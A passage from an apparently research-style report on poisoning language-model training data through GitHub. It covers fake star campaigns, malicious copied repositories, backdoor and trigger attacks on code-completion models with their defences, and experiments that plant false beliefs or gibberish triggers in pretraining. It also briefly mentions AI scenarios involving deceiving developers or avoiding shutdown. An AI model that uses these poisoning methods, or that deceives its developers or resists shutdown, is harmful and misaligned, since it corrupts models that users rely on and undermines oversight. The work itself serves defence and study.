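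Another archive, gitwal, does list who starred what and when, with 269 million stars up to September 2026, but it covers only 43% of the hours since 2013. If its recent coverage is similar, it would contain about 43 of every 100 stars delivered over several days. That could be enough for the lockstep signature, which needs 25 accounts per repository, but not for the campaign step. OSS Insight, a site that published statistics on GitHub events, announced in its *FAQ* that it would close on 4 December 2026 and leave its data for download.

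#### Which signs of fake stars survive

Outsiders can still study older stars much as before, but have lost most of the evidence on new ones.

| Sign | Stars up to mid-2025 | Stars since then |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that star once and stop | visible in GH Archive | unreliable, because of missing records |
| Accounts that move together | visible in GH Archive | partly visible in other archives |
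| A sudden jump in stars | visible | visible in GitHub's daily counts |
| Many stars but little other activity | visible | visible on the repository's page |

Hugging Face finished recording star counts for version 3 of The Stack in August 2025, so most of those stars date from before the archive deteriorated. Someone could still run StarScout on data from the first half of 2025, combine the results with the published list for earlier years, and count how many of the flagged repositories are in the dataset. Nobody outside GitHub could do this properly for a corpus with star counts from late 2026.

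Other detection methods have the same problem. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) presents a system for finding several kinds of abuse on GitHub, and that system uses StarScout to detect fake stars. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) flags a star if at least two of three conditions hold. The account is new, its profile is empty, or the repository received 50 or more stars in the same hour. Outsiders can no longer check the first two, which require the account's name. The third requires hourly totals, and GitHub's new service gives only daily ones.

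A jump in the daily count is weaker evidence. If Felix's repository gains 60 stars on Monday, 40 on Tuesday and none for the rest of the month, he may have bought them, or a popular newsletter may have mentioned his program. In the projects that *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* studied, the account details were sometimes better evidence than the jump. One project had a fairly small peak of 117 stars in an hour, but most of its flagged stars came from accounts opened that same day.

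Other signs are visible on the repository's page. In late November 2026, InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* advised readers to be wary of a brand-new account whose project has hundreds of stars but no watchers (users who have asked for notifications) and no releases. These signs work best against careless fakes, because Felix could publish a release in a few minutes and a seller could add forks.

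Old records can also reveal stars that GitHub has since removed. GH Archive records when a user adds a star but not when the star is removed. If the archive shows a repository had received 300 stars by early 2025 and GitHub now reports 40, most of those stars are gone. OSS Insight lists innocent reasons why the two figures can differ, such as the repository being renamed or made private for a while, so a researcher would have to rule those out.

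GitHub could restore some of the lost evidence without publishing names. Shen and Sood suggest that it show the ages of the accounts that starred a repository and the share of them with a substantial record of writing code. For the stars they bought, a chart of account ages would have shown 50 accounts created at about the same time.

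## Copied repositories with altered README files

Criminals already publish thousands of altered projects like Felix's. They copy a real program or invent one, then add a download link to the README, usually for software that steals passwords. They are trying to steal from people who install it, not to influence training data, but their campaigns show how much misleading repository text one group can produce and how long GitHub takes to remove it.

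### The Stargazers Ghost Network

*Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) describes more than 3,000 GitHub accounts that worked together to spread malware. The security company Check Point found over 2,200 malicious repositories in a short period of monitoring. The network's operators appear to have rented it out to other criminals, who supplied the malware.

The operators wrote their READMEs from templates. One template advertised ViewBot, a tool that supposedly raised view counts on social media. The operators changed a few names and features to produce versions for Twitch, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The template had a list of features, a warning about the platforms' terms of use and, in one version, a badge for the MIT licence. The download link at the top led to malware.

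The operators also divided the work between accounts. One account owned the repository, another edited the README, a third hosted the malware, and the rest starred and forked the repository. GitHub usually banned the account with the malware first. The operators then replaced only the link in the README. In one repository, they changed it six times in two weeks.

Stars made the repositories look trustworthy. In one campaign, more than 380 accounts starred about 30 repositories. An advertisement from July 2023 offered 100 stars for $10 and an account with an "aged" repository for $2. The cheapest website charged the same price per star a year later.

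GitHub removed about 1,559 of the network's repositories between May 2024 and the report's publication that July, but Terefos still found several hundred online. Hořejší and Terefos (2025) reported in *Fake Minecraft mods distributed by the Stargazers Ghost Network* that the network was still spreading malware in June 2025.

One of the repositories began as a genuine project. Its owner created it in February 2021, and 25 other accounts forked it that year. In June 2024 somebody added a malicious link to its README, and two of the forks then incorporated the change. Terefos thinks criminals had hijacked the owner's account and picked this repository because it was the account's most popular.

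### Ten thousand copies with an added link

In June 2026 a programmer reported a campaign much closer to what Felix does (Orchid, 2026, *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*). A Bing search for Orchid's own project turned up a stranger's repository with the same name and description. It contained the project's full history and listed Orchid as a contributor. The only change was a link in the README to a ZIP archive.

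Orchid wrote a script to look for others. It used GH Archive to find about 40,000 repositories whose owners uploaded changes between one and 24 times a day, then checked what had changed. About 10,000 matched the pattern of a copied history and a README with a ZIP link. A stricter version had found only 14, so the count depends heavily on how the pattern is defined.

The copies are new repositories, so The Stack's five-star minimum for forks doesn't apply to them. Many had been online for months and some for over a year. When Orchid reported the first two, GitHub took about six weeks to remove them.

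Stars seem to have mattered less here than search rankings. Orchid noticed that the criminals copied new projects instead of popular ones, and suspects this was because a copy of an obscure project can easily rank at the top for a rare search term.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories from some 6,600 accounts. Their ZIP archives contain the same kinds of files as those Orchid found, so the two counts probably overlap. Island's examples had at most 90 stars. One copied the name of a collection of add-ons for the AI model Claude. The copy had 63 stars, and the original had more than 67,000.

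Some copies change more of the README than a link. VPNCentral's *109 fake GitHub repositories spread SmartLoader and StealC malware* describes copies that kept most of the original code but replaced the project's guidance with download buttons. In *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* (2026), a programmer describes a copy whose README no longer explained how to build the program from its code. Someone had also rewritten the description, apparently with a language model, and dropped many technical details.

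Island also asked AI assistants to find add-ons. In one run, Claude Code found a malicious repository by itself and repeated the README's installation steps to the user. In other runs, it detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended another malicious repository. The assistants found these repositories by searching the web, so the test did not measure what they had learned in training.

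### Fake applications in late 2026

Other criminals use only a project's name. On 30 November 2026, InsiderLLM found nine repositories named after AI tools such as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. None contained any of the real tools' code. Each had an MIT licence, about 20 lines of Python that did almost nothing, and a README that led to a download page on another website.

The same night, another group of accounts put up repositories advertising video game cheats. Antipov (2026) reports in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* ("A new malicious repository every 30 seconds") that the security company JFrog discovered them. CyberSec24's *Fake GitHub Windows App Pages Spread Infostealers* (2026) summarises a third case, first reported by the news site BleepingComputer, in which READMEs offered Windows versions of ChatGPT, Zoom and other familiar programs.

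| Fake software | Repositories | Stars | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 9, created in about two hours | about 180 to 330 each | 3 gone the same day |
| Game cheats | 1,559, created in 11 hours | about 340,000 in all, or 218 per repository | about 500 from an earlier wave gone within a week |
| Windows applications | at least 480 | more than 300 on each of two examined | 213 gone within four days, 267 others found online later |

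The game cheat accounts supplied their own stars. There were 1,557 of them, and they starred one another's repositories.

A week later, Baskin (2026) reported an even larger count in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*. These totals can't safely be added together, because the investigators may have counted some of the same repositories.

### What a single snapshot catches

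Most of these READMEs would easily pass the rules in the earlier sections. They are mostly ordinary prose, many of the projects have permissive licences, and 180 stars meets every star threshold described so far. The main obstacle is that the repository has to be online when the crawler visits.

The fake applications of November 2026 came too late for version 3 of The Stack, whose crawler finished in August 2025. The repositories Terefos described in 2024 came too late for version 2 and would have had to stay online for about a year to get into version 3. Few probably did, since He and colleagues found that 90% of repositories with fake star campaigns had disappeared by January 2025. Orchid's copies are more likely to be in version 3, because some were already online in the summer of 2025.

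Suppose a crawler takes 80 days to work through a fixed list of repositories in random order. If GitHub deletes a repository four days after the crawl begins, the crawler has a 5% chance of reaching it in time. The chance is 50% for a repository that lasts 40 days, and one that lasts all 80 is certain to be downloaded. Replacing deleted repositories with new ones doesn't help criminals get into this crawl, because the new ones aren't on the list. A hijacked repository from 2021 would already be on the list.

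If GitHub deletes the repository after the crawler's visit, the text stays in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes the same weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Wikipedia periodically publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, and dataset builders use these instead of the live pages. If a false edit is on a page when Wikipedia copies it, the edit stays in the dataset even if an editor soon corrects the page. Someone who can predict when the page will be copied therefore needs the edit to last only briefly.

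Felix would find it harder to predict when a crawler will reach a particular repository among 224 million. He would also have less need to predict this, because GitHub has no editors who correct other people's READMEs. He could leave his false claim up for a year, and GitHub would have little reason to remove it if the repository contained no malware.

Versions 2 and 3 of The Stack appeared after Carlini and colleagues' paper but still use one snapshot of each repository. A builder could reduce the problem by visiting every repository again just before publication and dropping those that GitHub has removed. This would catch much of the malware but not Felix's README, and it would also exclude some harmless projects whose owners had deleted them or made them private.

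Deleting a repository doesn't remove copies of its README from other websites. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious repositories in public catalogues of AI add-ons, and some of these catalogues reproduced the README. A general web crawl could collect the text from those catalogues after GitHub had deleted the original.

### When the copy replaces the original

Suppose one of these criminals copies Harbourtide and adds a ten-word download line at the top of Mara's 1,000-word README. The line adds ten new five-word fragments and leaves the old ones intact, so the similarity is 996/1,006, or about 0.99. Even in a 28-word README, the same addition leaves the similarity just above The Stack's threshold of 0.7. Adding a link therefore almost never gets both versions into the training set.

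Version 3 can keep the criminal's README only if the copy is online when the crawler arrives. The copy must also have more stars than Mara's repository, or the same number of stars and more forks, unless Mara deleted her repository or made it private before the crawl. If the stars and forks are both equal, the licence usually can't break the tie because the criminal has copied that too, so version 3 keeps Mara's repository because it is older.

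Many of the new projects that Orchid's criminals copied probably had no stars, so a single star on the copy could have been enough. Forks are also easy to supply. One of the fake AI tools received 19 forks within ten seconds.

Version 2's rule would have favoured these copies more because it broke ties by the latest commit, and the criminals deleted and re-uploaded their last change every few hours or every day. Orchid suspects they did this to get around GitHub's security checks, but it would also have made their copies win almost every tie. Ranking by creation date would stop most of these copies, though an aged repository costs only $2.

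If a copy has its build instructions removed and its description rewritten by a language model, its similarity to the original can easily fall below 0.7, so the duplicate rule may not apply to it at all. The copy then needs no stars to be included in the training data alongside the original.

Invented programs have no original that could be kept in their place, but their READMEs may be near-duplicates of one another. Terefos prints two versions of the ViewBot README. Without their links and images, they share 118 of 174 five-word fragments, a similarity of about 0.68. This is so close to The Stack's threshold that its estimate of the similarity could fall on either side. If the criminals had changed only the platform's name, The Stack would probably have kept just one version.

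The criminals' most common change is to add a ZIP link to the README. Unlike Felix's claim of ten-second accuracy, the link doesn't change the description of what the program does, so a model trained on the copy would learn almost the same things about Harbourtide as it would from the original.

### Checking a released corpus

It is unclear whether any of these READMEs are in a released corpus. A good place to look would be the full collection of version 3 of The Stack, which includes near-duplicates and repository metadata. Orchid has published the names of all 10,000 copies. Trend Micro, another security company, has published addresses from an earlier campaign, which it describes in *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*. That campaign began before the crawl ended, so Trend Micro's list may produce more matches than lists from 2026.

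A researcher could start by matching the names, but would also have to read the README in the snapshot, because the criminals may have added the link after the crawler visited. The researcher could then use the cluster numbers to check whether the original project was also in the collection, and which of the two READMEs Hugging Face had kept for training.

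## Poisoned repositories and code-completion models

The criminals who copy repositories want people to install malware, but a more patient attacker could target the models that help people write software. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in *You Autocomplete Me*, two years before the first version of The Stack appeared. They studied code completion, in which a model suggests what should come next in an unfinished program, and treated both repositories and stars as a way into training data.

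### The attack and the role of stars

Schuster and colleagues considered an attacker who can put files into public repositories but has no other access to the model, its training or the programs people later write with it. The files contain many examples of an insecure choice in a particular situation. A model that trains on them may suggest the same choice to any programmer in that situation.

The owner of a repository already in the corpus could add the poisoned files directly. Anyone else first had to make a repository popular, because developers of completion models usually chose repositories by star count at the time. About 600 stars were enough to put a project among the top 5,000 Python repositories. Schuster and colleagues point out that one person with many accounts can raise a repository's star count, since any account can star any repository. They also note that several websites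 already sold stars and forks. At the lowest price offered in July 2024, 600 stars would have cost $60.

The researchers added poisoned files directly to a training corpus and measured what the model did afterwards, without buying stars or publishing a repository. Their results therefore apply only to files that have already passed selection.

### What the poisoned files changed

The corpus contained Python code from 2,800 repositories, picked at random from 3,400 of the most-starred. Schuster and colleagues trained two models on it. One copied the design of Pythia, a completion model that Microsoft had offered in its Visual Studio editor. The other was a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with over 100 million parameters. Each took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

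The attacks promoted three mistakes that programmers already make:

- ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of output, so that patterns stay visible;
- SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections;
- too few rounds of scrambling when a program turns a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

Most attacks used between 800 and 2,400 files. Schuster and colleagues don't give the total number of files, but the repositories in their test set suggest somewhat under 200,000, so 800 files would be roughly half a percent of the corpus.

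To measure the effect, the researchers took 1,500 real files from other repositories and inserted lines where a programmer has to make one of these choices. The table shows how often the insecure option was the model's first suggestion.

| Model | Insecure option | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% |
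| Pythia | ECB | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% |

The attack on GPT-2 was very effective, but the clean model already listed ECB among its top five suggestions in every file. The poisoned files only had to move it to the top of the list.

General tests would not have revealed the change. The correct answer was among the poisoned GPT-2 models' top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

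Schuster and colleagues also tried to target only one project's programmers. Files in the same project often share distinctive text near the top, such as a copyright notice or a module name, and the poisoned files linked that text to the insecure choice. This took 6,000 files for GPT-2 and worked less well. ECB became the first suggestion in 49.5% of the targeted projects' files, but also in 22% of other files. With Pythia and SSLv3, the figures were 96.7% and 11.7%.

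GPT-2 could use comments to recognise a project because it processed files as plain text. Pythia discarded comments before training. Current language models process files much as GPT-2 did.

### The defences tried in 2020

Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that try to detect poisoned files from unusual patterns in the model's internal activity. They gave the defender a big advantage by supplying some of the attacker's own files as examples. The methods still wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files, depending on the model and the attack. A developer who relied on them would have discarded much of the corpus and often kept many of the poisoned files.

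Comparing files for similarity didn't help protect a targeted project either. A standard plagiarism checker matched an average of 42 lines between the project and the attacker's files, and 46 lines between the project and randomly chosen files.

Fine-pruning, which repairs the finished model, worked better. The defender removes parts of the model that are mostly inactive on clean data, then trains it further on clean files. This cut GPT-2's first-place ECB suggestions from 100% to zero. It also lowered the model's general accuracy by about two percentage points, and Pythia's by about seven, whereas the poisoning had barely reduced accuracy. The method also requires a set of files known to be unpoisoned.

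### Insecure code inside comments

The poisoned files of 2020 contained the insecure code in plain view, so a dataset builder could find and delete them with static analysis tools, which programmers use to check code for such mistakes without running it. In one test in *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a published rule for one of these tools caught every poisoned file of this kind.

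They then designed two attacks, Covert and TrojanPuzzle, to avoid it. Covert puts the insecure code in a docstring, which the computer doesn't run and most analysis tools ignore. TrojanPuzzle does the same but also leaves out the most suspicious part of the code, so the model has to learn to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the programmer's file.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of Salesforce's CodeGen on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. The attacks targeted four kinds of security flaw, including one that lets outsiders read private files and one that lets them run their own database commands.

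For each flaw, the poisoned model had to complete 40 programs it had not seen. The table shows the percentage of programs for which at least one of the model's first ten suggestions contained the exact insecure code, averaged over the four flaws and three passes through the data. "Simple" is the 2020 approach.

| Attack | Where the insecure code is | 80,000 files | 160,000 files | Larger model, 80,000 files |
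|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | in the program | 42% | 36% | 35% |
| Covert | in docstrings | 41% | 35% | 35% |
| TrojanPuzzle | in docstrings, with a part missing | 20% | 20% | 19% |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the insecure code for about 4% of the programs. Covert did almost as well as Simple, so putting the insecure code in a docstring instead of in the program made very little difference. A dataset builder who checks only the code that runs can therefore miss text that changes what the model writes.

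Getting one insecure suggestion in ten is much easier than making the first suggestion insecure, which was the test Schuster and colleagues used. Aghakhani and colleagues also ran each test at three levels of randomness and reported the best result. TrojanPuzzle works only if the missing word appears in the programmer's file. The word appeared in 98% of relevant files for one flaw, but in only 37% for the database flaw.

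The effect also faded with more training. For the flaw that exposes private files, Covert's success rate fell from 77.5% after two passes through the data to 50% after ten, and TrojanPuzzle's fell from 52.5% to 17.5%. Fine-pruning weakened the attacks on this flaw but did not stop them.

#### Code in a docstring and claims in a README

These docstrings contained program code, not English sentences. The experiment shows that a model can learn code from a docstring and use it in a program, but not that a model trained on the sentence "Harbourtide predicts high water within ten seconds" will later repeat the claim.

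The closest equivalent in Felix's README would be a usage example. Many READMEs include short pieces of code for visitors to copy, and a model could plausibly learn insecure code from them, as it did from the docstrings. Aghakhani and colleagues trained only on Python files, so they didn't test this.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) comes closer to prose because it concerns models that describe code in English. Such a model trains on code paired with docstrings and learns to produce the docstring from the code, so if the docstring is false, the model learns to give a false description. The threat model again includes attackers who make their repositories more visible so that developers will collect them. But in these attacks the false description appears only when the code contains a trigger the attacker chose, whereas Felix would want his claim to appear whenever anyone asks about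 Harbourtide.

### Later defences

Many attacks on code models depend on a trigger, often an odd variable name or a line of code that does nothing. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for triggers by measuring how natural, or predictable, the code is. Programmers repeat themselves so much that a very simple model can often predict the next token from the previous three, and an inserted trigger makes the code harder to predict.

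The program KillBadCode deletes one token at a time and checks whether the rest of the file becomes more predictable. An unusual name in one file is weak evidence of poisoning, so the program adds up the results for each token across the whole dataset. It then removes every file that contains one of the most suspicious tokens.

In 20 tests, KillBadCode found all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. In one test, its simple model wrongly flagged 4% of clean samples, while CodeLlama, a much larger modern model, wrongly flagged 93%, probably because a large model can use the rest of the file to make sense of a strange token.

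Sun and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as finding faults and searching for code, but not on code completion or against TrojanPuzzle. Removing 8.3% of clean files may be acceptable for a small dataset, but it would remove hundreds of billions of tokens from a corpus the size of The Stack. The method would also have little to detect in Felix's README, because changing "two minutes" to "ten seconds" leaves a natural sentence.

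Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, shows how much harder poisoning is to detect without a trigger. The poisoned samples paired ordinary requests with working but insecure code. A static analysis tool did better than two methods that, like those from 2020, relied on the model's internal activity. When 60 of about 1,200 training samples had insecure code, the tool found 35 of the 60 but also flagged 80 clean samples. The models and the dataset were small, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

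Language models have since become much better at recognising insecure code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 recognised 12% of code samples that an attacker had disguised to get past it, and GPT-5 mini about 95%. A dataset builder could use such a model to check docstrings as well as programs, which would remove much of Covert's advantage.

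This defence works because the flaw is visible in the code itself, unlike the error in Felix's README.

### Tests on newer models

Yan and colleagues also recreated the earlier attacks on newer models, including StarCoder2. They fine-tuned 117 models, most with 7 billion parameters and the largest with 34 billion. For the attacked models, they poisoned between 1% and 5% of the fine-tuning data.

CodeScan is a program meant to detect a poisoned model without access to its training data. It gives the model 20 harmless unfinished programs and tries many possible next tokens. If one token repeatedly leads to code with the same structure, GPT-5 mini checks that code for a particular security flaw. CodeScan found nearly all the planted code and wrongly flagged about 7% of the clean models.

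The person running CodeScan has to choose in advance which flaws to look for. That is reasonable for security, where lists of common flaws exist, but there is no such list of false claims about software. To catch a false claim about Harbourtide's accuracy, someone would have to think to ask the model about it and know the right answer.

In the 2026 threat model, attackers still publish on GitHub and boost their repositories' popularity, much as Schuster and colleagues described in 2020. Yan and colleagues did not test that step either. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) made even larger open models write insecure code, but their attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so the attack does not rely on repositories or stars.

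### Backdoors that nobody planted

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for backdoors in models trained normally on data not known to be poisoned, and found them in every model they examined, including small versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. In one case, renaming one variable made StarCoder describe a function that closes something as one that opens a project.

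These natural backdoors are usually much weaker than planted ones. When Chen and colleagues asked StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder to describe code, the triggers changed a key word to its opposite in an average of 5% and 7% of cases, respectively. Attacks that planted a trigger in models that look for faults in code succeeded almost every time. One cause of the natural backdoors is bias in the training data. If a variable name occurs mostly in one kind of program, the model may rely too much on the name and too little on what the code does.

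This makes it harder to prove that somebody has poisoned a model. If a model repeats Felix's claim, it may have learned the claim from his README or guessed it from the many other READMEs that promise accuracy to within seconds.

### Whether the poisoned files would pass selection

Schuster and colleagues made most of their poisoned files by adding a few lines to real files from the same 2,800 repositories. They don't mention removing duplicates, so the model trained on both the originals and the altered copies.

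The Stack would treat many of these pairs as near-duplicates and keep the file from the repository with more stars. The originals came from some of the most popular Python projects on GitHub, most of which probably had more than 600 stars. An attacker with 600 stars could therefore have many files discarded, even though version 3 of The Stack has no general star threshold. This is a different reason for stars to matter from the one Schuster and colleagues had in mind.

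In the later experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates from their collection before adding the poison. The 160 poisoned files came from ten originals, with 16 copies of each, so removing exact duplicates afterwards would have left ten files for Simple and Covert. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could find such copies, but think an attacker could make them different enough to get through. They also suggest that a real attacker might do better with more originals and fewer copies.

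Other filters could catch Covert by accident because it puts the whole program inside a docstring, leaving almost nothing else in the file. For example, SantaCoder's limit on the ratio of comments to code would have excluded these files if it counted docstrings as comments.

### The objection from scale

A fine-tuning set of 80,000 files contains a little over 200 million tokens at typical file sizes. The training set of version 3 of The Stack, a pretraining corpus, has 4.9 trillion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Even if poisoned files passed selection, Felix would need almost 10 billion tokens of them to make up 0.2% of that set, or about 20 million READMEs the length of Mara's original one.

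Fine-tuning is also a good time to attack, because it comes last. A README in a pretraining corpus may appear early, followed by trillions of other tokens and then by further training to answer questions. This later training could plausibly weaken the README's effect, given the fading that Aghakhani and colleagues observed over ten passes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also cites a finding that pretrained models were easier to poison than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore overstate the danger to pretraining.

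The number of poisoned files may matter more than their share of the dataset. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files without adding poison, the success rates of the Simple and Covert attacks fell by only about six percentage points, and TrojanPuzzle's hardly changed. For the flaw that exposes private files, they tripled the set to 240,000 files and saw no significant difference. They attribute this to large language models' ability to memorise rare pieces of training text. But only pretraining experiments can show whether the result holds when the dataset is 20,000 times larger rather than three times.

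The 2020 experiment supports the reply in one respect. Schuster and colleagues mixed the poisoned data into the full training corpus and trained GPT-2 on it for only one pass, so the attack didn't depend on a separate fine-tuning stage. However, the corpus was very small by current standards.

The amount of competing text may matter more than the size of the whole corpus. In a sample of about 230,000 files, Aghakhani and colleagues found only 88 that used the safe code for the flaw that exposes private files. At that rate, the fine-tuning set of 80,000 files would have contained about 30, far fewer than the 160 poisoned files, and the attacks using that flaw did very well. The attacks did worst with a flaw that had 1,345 safe files in the same sample, or about 460 in the fine-tuning set.

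Four flaws are too few to confirm the pattern, and it isn't perfect. A third flaw had about 300 safe files in the fine-tuning set, but the attacks still did well. Aghakhani and colleagues offer another explanation for the hardest case. They found the insecure code only seven times in 18,310 repositories, so the base model had probably seen very little of it.

If competing text matters most, an obscure program like Harbourtide is an easy target, because a corpus with trillions of tokens may contain only one or two other descriptions of it. If familiarity matters most, Felix's claim could be hard to teach, because the model would know almost nothing about Harbourtide beforehand.

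## Can claims written in repositories change what a model says?

Felix wants a model to tell sailors that Harbourtide is accurate to within ten seconds, not to write insecure code. How much text he would need depends on whether a model is influenced by the number of documents that make a claim or by their share of the corpus. For a corpus the size of The Stack, the two amounts differ by a factor of thousands.

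### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the objection from scale directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

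Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

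Souly and colleagues then taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean text, the effect slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when they fine-tuned finished models to drop their safeguards after a trigger.

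All of these models learned only to respond to a trigger, which is probably much easier to teach than a belief. If the trigger phrase is rare enough, no clean document teaches the model to respond to it differently. Gibberish is also easy to teach, because any nonsense will do. Felix, however, needs the model to mention one particular figure when people ask about Harbourtide in their own words.

His case resembles a trigger in that "Harbourtide" is a very rare word, so a model has little else to connect with it. The figure of 250 documents may therefore be a rough guide for claims about an obscure program, but a poor one for claims about Linux or Python, which millions of other files describe.

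### False comparisons taught in pretraining

A year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to change what models say without using a trigger. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. For this attack they chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which they always favoured the wrong answer. The poisoned documents were short conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and an assistant gives the chosen answer.

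The researchers then trained the models to be helpful and safe, as developers do before releasing a chatbot, but the bias remained. One 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave false areas for both.

Most of the evidence is less direct than that answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the models questions held back from training and compared the probabilities the models assigned to two prepared replies. They counted a model as biased if it assigned the false reply a higher probability, even if it would have written something else when answering freely.

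They also tested three attacks that used triggers. One made the model produce gibberish and another made it reveal private instructions, and both survived the later training. The third, meant to weaken the model's safeguards, had no measurable effect on safety. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The team did not try doses below 0.1% for the false comparisons, so a smaller dose might also work.

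The experiment also can't show whether the share or the number of tokens matters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million.

### False facts taught to finished models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked much more closely at what a model does with a false claim. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that treat a false fact as true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. In the main experiments, they taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model already trained as a chatbot. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

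The researchers say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like things it learned in the usual way. To test this, they taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also warned models that part of their training had been false, told them to reason from first principles, and had a second model argue against the false fact for four rounds. Most of the beliefs survived, and some models urged the second model to accept the false fact.

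Implausible facts did worse. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By contrast, nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted some false facts about recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. In a smaller model, the researchers found no simple pattern of internal activity that separated these false facts from true ones.

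The claim about Harbourtide's accuracy is more like the Indonesian example than the gravity one, because most models will have learned nothing about it. Ten seconds may still be a poor choice for the false figure, because wind and air pressure can shift high water by minutes, and a model that has learned something about tides might be less likely to accept it.

#### How many documents it took

The team repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens.

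They also rewrote the documents to find out which features mattered. Stating the claim directly and consistently helped a great deal, while realism mattered much less. Adding well-known people and institutions, or removing every sign of authority, made no difference. If this holds for pretraining, Felix would gain little by inventing an endorsement from a harbour master, and The Stack's removal of names would do little to weaken the effect of his claim.

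Paraphrases of a single text were enough to make a model give the false answer to a direct question, but the researchers needed many different kinds of document to make it apply the claim to related problems.

These conditions were favourable for teaching a false fact, and they don't apply to a README in a pretraining corpus. Half of the documents in this training were false, and it came after all the model's other training.

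#### Knowing a claim and using it

The safety lab Apollo Research has had less success getting models to act on such facts. Its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (May 2026) describes training on about 9,600 longer documents, totaling 20.5 million tokens. The models often recalled the fact when asked directly but ignored it during a task where it was relevant.

Documents worked better when they were closer to the task. If a test involved repairing a TypeScript program, a document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might have no effect, while one about what those regulators require in TypeScript programs could work. This suggests that a model could repeat Felix's ten-second claim when asked about Harbourtide and still not recommend the program to someone planning a trip.

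Apollo's researchers also found that training a model on the same documents three times often worked better than training it once on three times as many. This matters for repository text because some corpus builders, including the Olmo 3 developers, repeat their GitHub data.

### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

Other experiments test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

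For 2,671 of these scenarios, the researchers had other language models write documents, such as research papers, news reports and fiction, in which an AI faces a similar choice. They trained one model on documents in which the AI behaves badly and another on documents in which it behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

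| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
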